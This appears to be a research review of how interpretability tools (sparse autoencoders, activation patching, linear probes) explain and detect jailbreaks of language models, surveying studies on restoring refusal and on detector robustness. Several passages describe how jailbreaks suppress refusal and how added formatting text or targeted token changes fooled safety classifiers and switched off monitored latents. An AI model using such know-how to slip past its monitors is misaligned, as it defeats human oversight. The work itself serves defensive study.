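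Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a simple baseline for results like these. They compare patching a chosen part of an activation with copying the whole activation, which involves no selection. On one benchmark, a leading method for learning directions scored a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output the opposite way. Methods that reward a larger effect tend to pick such parts.

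LOCA should be less prone to this overall, because its objective stops rewarding changes once the prediction matches the plain run. At each step, though, it picks the pair with the largest predicted effect. Copying the entire activation at the same tokens would show whether the network itself produces an effect that large. If the whole activation restored less refusal than the single direction did, the rest of the plain request's activation would be reducing refusal at that token, and the simple explanation would depend on leaving it out.

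### The first word as a stand-in for refusal

For the counts of six and nine, "refusal" means that the patched run's most likely first token matches the first token of the original refusal. This is a weak standard because, as Kazei's experiments showed, a model can start its answer like a refusal and then not refuse.

The standard fails when a jailbroken answer begins with the same word as the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja found 102 such cases among 1,018 eligible pairs for Llama (10%) and 82 among 1,504 for Gemma 2 (5.5%). In one example, the model refuses and then gives a second, compliant answer in "Developer Mode". In another, the jailbreak calls for several numbered pieces of writing, so the answer begins with the Roman numeral I, which matches the first word of "I cannot". LOCA has almost nothing to correct in these cases, because the predictions for the first token already agree. These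 cases are concentrated in a few types of attack, so a researcher could exclude them in advance.

Kumar and Ahuja used the HarmBench classifier to judge complete responses to 50 Llama prompts. LOCA prevented harmful answers more often than the two earlier methods at every layer. However, the classifier judged responses produced after all 20 patches, so this result doesn't establish that six patches are enough for a complete refusal. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that future work could match the first several tokens of the answer instead of only the first.

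### Few latents for each prompt

A small repair might also mean that the model was close to refusing anyway. Lee and colleagues wrote three harmless requests that Gemma 2 2B answered but was close to refusing, including one for a strategy for hugging someone. Adding a single early-layer latent across the prompt, at about its highest normal activation, made the model refuse. With a latent for sexual content, it objected to sexually explicit material, and with one for infectious disease, it declined to help with a laboratory experiment because of a dangerous pathogen. On the hugging prompt, random latents had a smaller effect on the refusal direction.

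A jailbreak that only just succeeds would leave the model close to refusing, so one or two patches could restore refusal whatever the attack had changed. The firearms example wasn't that close, at least at layer 3, where the probability of the refusal's first word was still only about 2% after the first patch. It would help to know whether the prompts in the test set that needed few patches were already close to refusal before patching.

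The few latents that restore refusal may differ from prompt to prompt. Six patches on each of 225 prompts make 1,350 changes, which could involve a few dozen latents or more than a thousand. Kumar and Ahuja don't tally which latents recur, but the collection they drew on gives some reason to expect variety. Kirch and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes were accurate on the kinds of attack they had trained on but transferred only within families of attacks, so different families probably depend on different features of the prompt. Running LOCA over the whole test set and counting how often each latent appears for each attack method would show whether the repairs use many of the same latents.

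## Latents as jailbreak detectors

If jailbreaks worked by switching a few dedicated latents on or off, a classifier that read those latents should recognise jailbreaks it had never seen. Several groups have built classifiers of roughly this kind and compared them with ones that read the model's activations directly. The results depend heavily on what the classifier has to predict. Some studies label a prompt by whether the request is harmful, others by whether the model complies. A successful jailbreak is therefore grouped with harmful requests under the first scheme, but with harmless ones under the second, because the model answers both.

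### Sparse and dense probes

These classifiers are probes. A dense probe reads the whole activation vector h and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the bias b from labelled examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means 4,096 weights. A k-sparse probe reads only k latents:

p = sigmoid(Σ w_i z_i + b), summed over the k chosen latents.

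A dense probe can use anything that separates the training examples, including incidental differences such as punctuation. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a handful of them should have fewer incidental differences to rely on, and so should generalise better to unfamiliar prompts.

### Google DeepMind's test on unseen jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this expectation in 2025. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, and labelled prompts with that intent "harmful" even if a jailbreak got the model to answer.

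They used different sources and different tricks for training and for the final test.

| | Training | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Added jailbreaks | Three persona or role-play prompts, one GCG suffix | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmful text with an innocent task | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |

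The last row makes the task harder because a probe that reacts to dangerous words will wrongly flag a request to count them. Where the jailbreaks differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set.

The dense probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unseen test set. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit the training data. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unseen set, where Smith and colleagues had predicted they would do better.

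When a harmful request is wrapped in a jailbreak, Gemma's activations still encode its harmfulness, and a linear probe can detect it. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. But no single latent carries this information, and a small set of latents carries it less reliably than the full activation vector.

Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Even a perfect dictionary may not express "harmful intent" as a simple combination of a few concepts. The dictionary may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. They suspect a mixture. They do have evidence that the dictionary discards useful information, which apparently matters more on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained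 on the original activations when the test prompts were familiar, but 0.048 lower on the unseen set. With the fine-tuned dictionary, the gap on the unseen set was 0.039.

The test gives limited evidence about jailbreaks, because each score covers the whole unseen set, which differs from the training data in its requests and harmless prompts as well as in its jailbreaks. The dense probe scored too high to have failed on many of the harmful prompts, since ranking even a tenth of them at random would lower a perfect score to 0.95. The sparse probes' drops in score are harder to interpret, because they could come from the new jailbreaks or from harmless prompts that sound toxic. There were also only two unseen jailbreaks, and the one optimised suffix was in the training set, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of probe would recognise a new suffix.

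The comparison was also slightly unfair to the latents. While checking which latents best separated the two training sets, the team found one for question marks and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training, so the dense probe benefited from the correction of a flaw that the SAE had revealed.

The result fits a wider pattern. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simple baselines across many datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes rarely beat the baselines, and did so mainly when the labels were badly corrupted and perhaps when data were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues add that simple methods could also find accidental patterns in datasets, but they don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

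### Anthropic's more favourable result

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had more success with latents in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they describe as preliminary work. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using activations from Claude 3 Sonnet and a small 18-layer model. The classifiers took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt as input.

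On synthetic prompts, the classifier built on latents did about as well as the one built on raw activations or slightly better, but it did slightly worse on a dataset of human prompts. Its clearest advantage was on a version of the synthetic prompts that the team had translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where it reached an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. In one example, rewriting a student's question about recovery from pneumonia in text-message spelling changed the raw-activation classifier's output, while the latent classifier still labelled the question harmless.

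Some jailbreaks also hide a request in another language or an encoding, so this kind of robustness is relevant. But Bricken and colleagues didn't test prompts that had made a model misbehave, and their conditions favoured latents in ways that the DeepMind test did not. They trained the dictionaries on extra biology text. Their classifier could use any number of latents, subject to a penalty on large weights, and taking the maximum over the prompt gave it roughly 100 times as many active latents as reading the last token. Biological weapons are also a narrower subject than harmful intent in general, so the dictionary is more likely to have latents that match that subject. One simplified decision tree used just three latents, all concerned with dangerous pathogens and how to handle or spread them. Trees were easy to read but performed worse than the full classifiers.

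The researchers also found a latent that had misled the classifier. It fired on academic formatting instructions, which appeared mostly in the harmless training prompts, so the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. The team added each of three pieces of formatting text to 300 harmful prompts, producing 900 prompts. The latent classifier and the one that used raw activations both labelled almost all of them harmless. Text chosen by looking at the raw activations was far less effective.

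So the dense classifier had the same weakness, although a reader could not have seen this from its weights. In this small, clear case, added text changed a safety-related decision through a latent unrelated to harm. The decision was the classifier's, so the case doesn't show whether the language model's own refusals can fail in the same way.

Anthropic has since tested low-compute safety classifiers that reuse a model's internals. Its published summary describes linear probes on activations and partly retrained layers, but no sparse autoencoder dictionary. The best method slightly outperformed a separate classifier about a quarter the size of the model, while adding roughly one layer of computation. The tests included prompts that outside red-teamers had written to attack other classifiers. Anthropic advises against taking the scores at face value until someone has attacked these classifiers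 directly.

### Predicting harm or predicting compliance

Unlike DeepMind, Yeo and colleagues found that a sparse probe outperformed a dense one on rewritten requests. They trained both probes on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on held-out plain requests and on rewritten ones from WildJailbreak. The sparse probe used only the refusal latents they had identified in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the rewritten requests, it scored 0.85 in Gemma and 0.66 in Llama, while the dense probe scored 0.52 and 0.03.

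A score of 0.03 is far below the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing on a two-way choice, so the probe must be responding consistently to something. The score is so low because Yeo and colleagues tested only rewritten requests that the model had answered, and counted "harmless" as the correct prediction for these. They reasoned that a probe which had isolated refusal should detect no refusal in a successful jailbreak.

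The "random" control in their results confirms this reading. In Gemma it scored 0 on plain harmful requests and 1.0 on successful jailbreaks, and in Llama it scored 0.99 and 0.01. A probe that gives every prompt the same answer would get these scores, but only if the two groups have opposite correct labels. Subtracting a probe's score on successful jailbreaks from 1 therefore gives the share of them that it called harmful.

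| Model and probe | Score on plain harmful requests | Score on successful jailbreaks | Share of jailbreaks called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, dense | 0.85 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Gemma, refusal latents | 0.88 | 0.85 | 15% |
| Llama, dense | 0.97 | 0.03 | 97% |
| Llama, refusal latents | 0.83 | 0.66 | 34% |

Llama's dense probe is an excellent detector of harmful requests. It flags disguised requests as often as plain ones, although its training data included no disguised ones. The refusal latents would miss two-thirds of the jailbreaks in Llama and 85% of them in Gemma. Yeo and colleagues describe the dense probe as overfitting to the harmful label, but a safety team would probably want a detector that flags harmful requests whether or not they are disguised.

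This removes most of the conflict with DeepMind's result. Both experiments suggest that a dense probe can detect harm that persists through a jailbreak. Gemma 2 2B is a partial exception, since its dense probe caught only about half of the jailbreaks. It is much smaller than DeepMind's model, and its probe was trained without jailbreaks. The attacks also differed, since DeepMind's jailbreaks mostly put text around the request, whereas rewriting removes the dangerous words.

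The sparse probe predicts whether the model will comply. That is useful, but the test makes the prediction easy because it includes only successful jailbreaks, and Yeo and colleagues had already found that those suppress the refusal latents. The fairest comparison would be with the projection r·h onto the refusal direction, a single number that needs no dictionary. If it did as well, the result would be about refusal and not specific to latents. A dense probe trained to separate refused requests from answered ones would be another good baseline. The dense probe they used could have learned either harm or refusal, because the two mostly coincide on plain requests.

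The two probes might work better together. A prompt that the dense probe flags as harmful but that shows little sign of refusal is a good candidate for a jailbreak. In Llama, the dense probe flagged 97% of successful jailbreaks, and the refusal latents showed no refusal on 66%. Both conditions therefore held for at least 63% of successful jailbreaks, compared with at most 17% of plain harmful requests. In Gemma, the minimum for successful jailbreaks is only 33%. The reported results include no scores for harmless requests, though, and the combination's usefulness would depend on how often it flagged those.

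### From one kind of jailbreak to another

A general jailbreak detector needs some property that successful jailbreaks share. Kirch and colleagues' probes, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, showed limited transfer, which bears on whether such a property exists. The probes were either linear or small neural networks. They used activations at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers, and labels from the HarmBench classifier.

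The probes were more than 80% accurate on kinds of attack seen in training for two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers then trained ten sets of probes on the ten most successful attacks, leaving a different attack out of each set's training data. Accuracy on the omitted attack often fell below chance. The average was typically under 70%, and few probes exceeded 80%. The Mistral model was the exception, but it had no explicit safety training, so the attacks that succeeded on it may have had less to do with overcoming refusal.

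The poor transfer of the linear probes is only indirect evidence about latents, since Kirch and colleagues didn't use a sparse autoencoder. But latents are computed from the same activations the probes read. If jailbreak success depended on the same few latents at the last token, a linear probe should find a direction close to their combined effect, and that direction should transfer. The poor transfer is therefore some evidence against a small shared set of latents.

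How much the probe results matter depends on what the probes learned. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best attack succeeded 40% of the time and the median one 4%. Suppose a dataset contains only those two attacks, each applied to 300 requests, giving 120 successes from the first and 12 from the second. If the successes were matched with an equal number of randomly chosen failures, a probe could be right about 76% of the time just by predicting success whenever the first attack's wording appeared and failure otherwise. Such a probe would have learned nothing about why jailbreaks work, and couldn't predict whether a third attack would succeed. The real probes may have learned a good deal more than this. Balancing successes and failures within each attack would rule out the shortcut, but the researchers balanced them only over the whole dataset.

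The held-out tests also include few successful attacks. On Llama 3.2 3B, even the best attack worked on only 14% of requests, or about 42 prompts. Because HarmBench counts a vague or useless answer as a failed attack, a probe has to predict both that the model won't refuse and that it will produce something harmful. The refusal latents might be a common factor in whether the model refuses but unrelated to whether its answer is harmful.

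Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features could exist in a form their probes can't detect. OpenAI's toxic persona latent suggests a middle position, in which features are shared within a family of attacks but not across all of them. It recognised one family well, so it should be poor at recognising the others. Detectors with one or two latents for each family could be practical but might still fail on a new kind of jailbreak.

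### Small changes to the input

A detector built on latents also needs them to behave predictably when the wording changes. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 by comparing the most active latents before and after changing a single token. When the token was chosen to cause disruption, only about 20–30% of the original latents remained among the most active. Even replacing one word with a synonym removed about 30% of the original latents from that group.

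The model's own activations were much steadier. The disruptive changes raised the miss rate of a linear probe, trained on those activations to recognise harmful prompts, by at most 2.3 percentage points. The prompts were short, mostly 10 to 20 tokens, so one token was a sizeable part of each. Even so, the contrast suggests that much of the instability comes from the dictionary. Many latents are probably close to their activation thresholds, so a small change in h can turn some on and others off.

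Changes in which latents fire are hard to interpret on adversarial text. An optimised suffix adds many strange tokens, so many of the active latents should change whether or not the suffix works. A small change to the text can also silence a latent while the model's own activations barely move.

It also means that an attacker who knew which latents a monitor was watching might be able to stop them from firing. In the targeted tests, the researchers could switch off about 90% of the latents they selected. Dense probes aren't necessarily safer, because the changes in this experiment targeted only the latents. A fair comparison would attack both. Bricken and colleagues' formatting text fooled both of their classifiers, including the dense one.

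Strong activations seem to survive ordinary rewording better than weak ones. The synonym swaps didn't switch off any of the most active latents the researchers tracked, but they did reshuffle the rest of the list. A study that weights latents by activation, or sets a threshold well above zero, should therefore be less sensitive to incidental wording than one that counts every latent above zero.

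## What the dictionaries may miss on jailbreak text

The number of latents a jailbreak seems to involve depends on the dictionary as well as the model. If two groups studied the same attack on the same model with different dictionaries, one could count three latents and the other thirty.

### Web text and chat text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs that differed only in their training text. Both had 32,768 latents and covered the same middle layer of the very small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The researchers trained one on web text and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chatbot conversations in which OpenAI found jailbreaks, using 400 million tokens each. They then put both kinds of text into the model's chat format and tested each SAE on each kind. The table gives the share of variance that the reconstruction explained, with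 L0 in brackets.

| Training text | Tested on chats | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% (57) | 74.2% (71) |
| Web text | 75.4% (75) | 80.8% (63) |

Both SAEs reconstructed activations less well on unfamiliar text, and 12 to 14 more latents fired per token. A jailbreak prompt that differs from the training text may therefore activate extra latents regardless of how the jailbreak works.

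The difference was much larger for refusal. The researchers computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and tried to rebuild it from a limited number of latents. They needed more than 32 latents from the web dictionary to do better than a single latent from the chat dictionary. Someone using only the web dictionary would conclude that refusal is spread over dozens of latents, even though one latent in the chat dictionary captures a good part of it.

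The top latents in the two dictionaries also had different labels. Of the three that contributed most in the chat dictionary, two fired at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless ones. In the web dictionary, the top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and the second fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry. The web latent closest to the refusal direction responded to dangerous words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text contains plenty of harmful words but few harmful instructions, so an SAE with limited capacity gains little from a latent for harmful instructions.

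An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the training text mattered more than the model.

This evidence comes from one tiny model, with a single SAE of an older design for each setting. But the group took up the question because Krzyzanowski had already found the refusal direction spread over many latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Yeo and colleagues studied the chat version of that model with dictionaries from the same suite.

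### Transfer from base to chat models

An earlier study by the same group, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), was more reassuring. The group trained SAEs on web text for both the base and chat versions of a model, inserted each one into the other version, and measured how much worse the model's next-token predictions became. In Mistral 7B, the base SAE did almost as well in the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, though it used more latents per token. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. The first-generation Gemma 2B was the exception, apparently because fine-tuning had changed its weights unusually far. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found that SAEs transferred reasonably well for Mistral and badly for Gemma.

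The two studies are compatible because the transfer test averages over ordinary web text, where refusal rarely matters. A dictionary can therefore pass the test and still represent refusal poorly.

The SAEs also failed to reconstruct a few tokens with unusually large activations, which the group excluded from most of the analysis. These were under 1% of all tokens. In the chat version of Mistral, 53% of them were the token that starts every text and 46% were newlines. A jailbreak wrapper with headings and numbered lists has many more newlines than a plain request, so a few badly reconstructed tokens could distort a comparison that pools over the whole prompt.

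The group fixed the problem by training the Mistral base SAE for another 5 million tokens on the chat model's activations, which made it about as good as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

When Kumar and Ahuja looked for the few changes that restore refusal, they found Llama's latents "significantly easier" to interpret than Gemma 2's. They attribute this to the Llama dictionary, whose training text included chats and misaligned answers, while the Gemma dictionaries were trained only on pretraining text. Kumar and Ahuja call this observation anecdotal, and the two models differ in other ways. Even in Llama, they found the early layers slow and error-prone to interpret, which they blame mostly on the limitations of SAEs.

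### What changed with Gemma Scope 2

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) applied the low-compute fix to the whole Gemma 3 family. They started each chat SAE from the matching base SAE and trained it further on chats. The user prompts came from two public collections, one of them LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models wrote the answers. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes real jailbreaks, so the chat SAEs probably learned from some readable attacks, but optimised suffixes are probably much rarer in that collection.

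Google DeepMind's technical paper on the suite contains no jailbreak experiment. Its introduction mentions jailbreaks as a behaviour that dictionaries spanning several layers could help explain, and its list of open problems includes detecting and fixing jailbreaks and working out why they succeed or fail. The evaluations mostly use text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, so they don't show how well the chat SAEs reconstruct a persona prompt, let alone a suffix.

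Researchers also haven't made full use of the chat-tuned SAEs yet. Kumar and Ahuja describe their Gemma dictionaries, including those for Gemma 3, as trained on base-model activations. Repeating their Gemma 3 search with the chat-tuned SAEs would show whether the average of nine patches falls and whether the labels become clearer.

### The error is not just noise

Better training text reduces the reconstruction error e but doesn't remove it. Several studies suggest that e has structure, so it may hide a mechanism, which random noise would be unlikely to do.

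*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites a finding by Gurnee that SAE errors are "pathological". Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small, an old model, with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors equally far from the original activations. For residual-stream SAEs, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did.

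The choice of random vector matters, though. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) used random directions that follow the statistics of the model's real activations, and found that the errors of ordinary SAEs had about the same effect as these directions. The errors may therefore affect the model more than arbitrary noise just because they lie among the directions the model uses, while the model is insensitive to most arbitrary directions. Either way, the part of the activation that the SAE discards can affect the answer to a jailbreak prompt more than its size suggests. The paper also found that sparser ordinary SAEs disturb the model more.

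*Decomposing the Dark Matter* finds that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same passages poorly, so a wider dictionary is unlikely to help with a type of text that a narrow one handles badly. The part of the error that can't be predicted this way may be different in kind, and the paper proposes that the SAE itself introduces some error.

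None of these measurements used jailbreak text, and nobody appears to have published a dictionary's reconstruction error on optimised suffixes. When Saiyed and colleagues inserted an SAE into the model, they measured how removing the error affected attack success, not the size of the error. The closest guide is the loss of five to seven points that Kissane and colleagues found between chats and web text. Chats and web text are both readable, so I expect the loss on gibberish to be greater.

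### How interference could leave no trace

SAEs are particularly likely to miss interference. As Stevinson and colleagues describe it, interference can consist of many weak readings, and both JumpReLU and top-k SAEs drop weak readings while keeping a few strong ones.

Suppose a suffix adds 200 unrelated features to the activation, each at a strength of 0.5, and the matching latents all have a threshold of 1. None of them fires. If each feature's direction has a dot product of −0.02 with the refusal direction r, together they shift the reading of refusal by

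200 × 0.5 × (−0.02) = −2.

Suppose the suffix also lowers one refusal latent by 2, and that latent's decoder vector has a dot product of 0.25 with r, so it contributes −0.5. The total drop is then 2.5, of which 2 comes from the error. A list of changed latents would contain only that refusal latent, and the effective number N, computed from latents alone, would be 1. This would look like a perfectly targeted mechanism, although 80% of the drop came from interference.

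These numbers are invented, and the error could just as well hide a targeted mechanism. A suffix might exploit one specific feature that web text almost never activates, and a dictionary trained on web text would probably lack a latent for that feature. A large error term therefore leaves open whether the suffix works through a targeted mechanism.

### Three latents or thirty

Even where the reconstruction is good, the number of active latents depends on settings the dictionary's makers chose. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs with a penalty for departing from a target L0. For most purposes, Google DeepMind recommends the versions with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60, compared with nearly 100 for the standard dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope. A researcher moving from the old suite to the new one should expect 40% to 70% fewer active latents per token, even without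 a jailbreak. If an attack makes three strong changes and 27 weak ones, the denser dictionary might record all 30, while the sparser one might record only the three strong ones and leave the rest in the reconstruction error.

Widening a dictionary has a different effect, which *A is for Absorption* describes. A latent for mathematics in a small SAE tends to split into latents for algebra, geometry and so on in a larger one. Suppose an attack works on ten requests, each about a different crime, by weakening the same three concepts in each. Weakening them contributes −4, −3 and −3 respectively to the refusal reading. A narrow dictionary has one latent for each concept, while a wide one has ten, one per crime.

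| Count | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents changed on any one request | 3 | 3 |
| Latents changed on at least one of the ten | 3 | 30 |
| Latents changed on all ten | 3 | 0 |
| N, from contributions averaged over the ten | 2.9 | 29 |

For the last row, the narrow dictionary gives an N of 10² / (16 + 9 + 9), or about 2.9. In the wide dictionary, each latent contributes on only one request in ten, so ten latents average −0.4 and twenty average −0.3, and N is 10² / (1.6 + 1.8), or about 29. The model does the same thing in both columns. Splitting doesn't change the count for a single prompt, but it inflates any count that pools prompts and can make one shared mechanism look like ten separate ones.

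*A is for Absorption* reports that a general latent often fails to fire on cases that a more specialised version of it covers. This absorption complicates any claim that a jailbreak suppressed a latent. If rewording moves a request from a case the general latent covers to one that a specialised latent has absorbed, the general latent stops firing even though the model represents the harm as strongly as before. Gemma Scope 2 is trained with the Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't seem to be enough to solve the problem.

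Which latents an SAE learns also varies from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on one of Llama 3 8B's feedforward networks, only 30% of the latents recurred across runs. The latents with the largest effects may be more stable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the top-ranked latents were 87% reproducible for Gemma 2 2B and 92% for Gemma 2 9B.

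That work also explains why a count can be meaningless on certain tokens. In three other models, when a standard SAE with a budget of 64 latents processed tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the latents it used were related to one dominant direction, leaving almost none to describe the content of the text.

### Which earlier results hold up

Unsuitable training text mostly casts doubt on findings that a latent is missing or that refusal is spread over many latents. Yeo and colleagues' seven shared latents in Gemma might be only one or two in a dictionary trained on chats. The finding about OpenAI's toxic persona latent is less doubtful, because the latent picked out persona jailbreaks well even though it came from a base-model dictionary. Training text also doesn't explain all the failures of latents as detectors, since DeepMind's best single latent still did worse than the dense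 probe after the dictionary was trained further on chats.

Because of the error term, a short list of latents may not be the whole explanation, especially for optimised suffixes. The attention-head experiment on Qwen and the separation of harmfulness from refusal are unaffected because neither used a dictionary. Steering and patching results also still hold as findings about behaviour where the researchers kept the error in place, as Assogba and colleagues and Kumar and Ahuja did. Some suffixes optimised through an SAE worked on Gemma 2 9B without any error term.

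The choice of dictionary affects the counts most. Yeo and colleagues' seven and ten latents aren't comparable with CC-Delta's tens to hundreds. The 6 to 8 patches in Llama and 12 in Gemma 2 2B may reflect differences between the dictionaries as much as between the models. A wider dictionary could even lower LOCA's count, because the search has more directions to choose from and may find one that has the effect of two.

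Comparisons within a single dictionary are much more reliable. Saiyed and colleagues' suffixes shared about as many latents on Gemma as random strings did, and both figures come from the same SAE with the same L0. Yeo and colleagues saw a larger fall in refusal latents under successful rewrites than under failed ones. Absorption can't easily explain that difference, since the failed rewrites also reworded the request.

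Gemma Scope 2 would allow a direct test of how much the results depend on the choice of dictionary. At four layers of each model, it has residual-stream SAEs in four widths, from 16,000 to a million latents, and at three levels of L0, with extra random seeds for one combination. Running the same successful and failed jailbreaks through all of them would show whether the number of latents involved changes with these settings.
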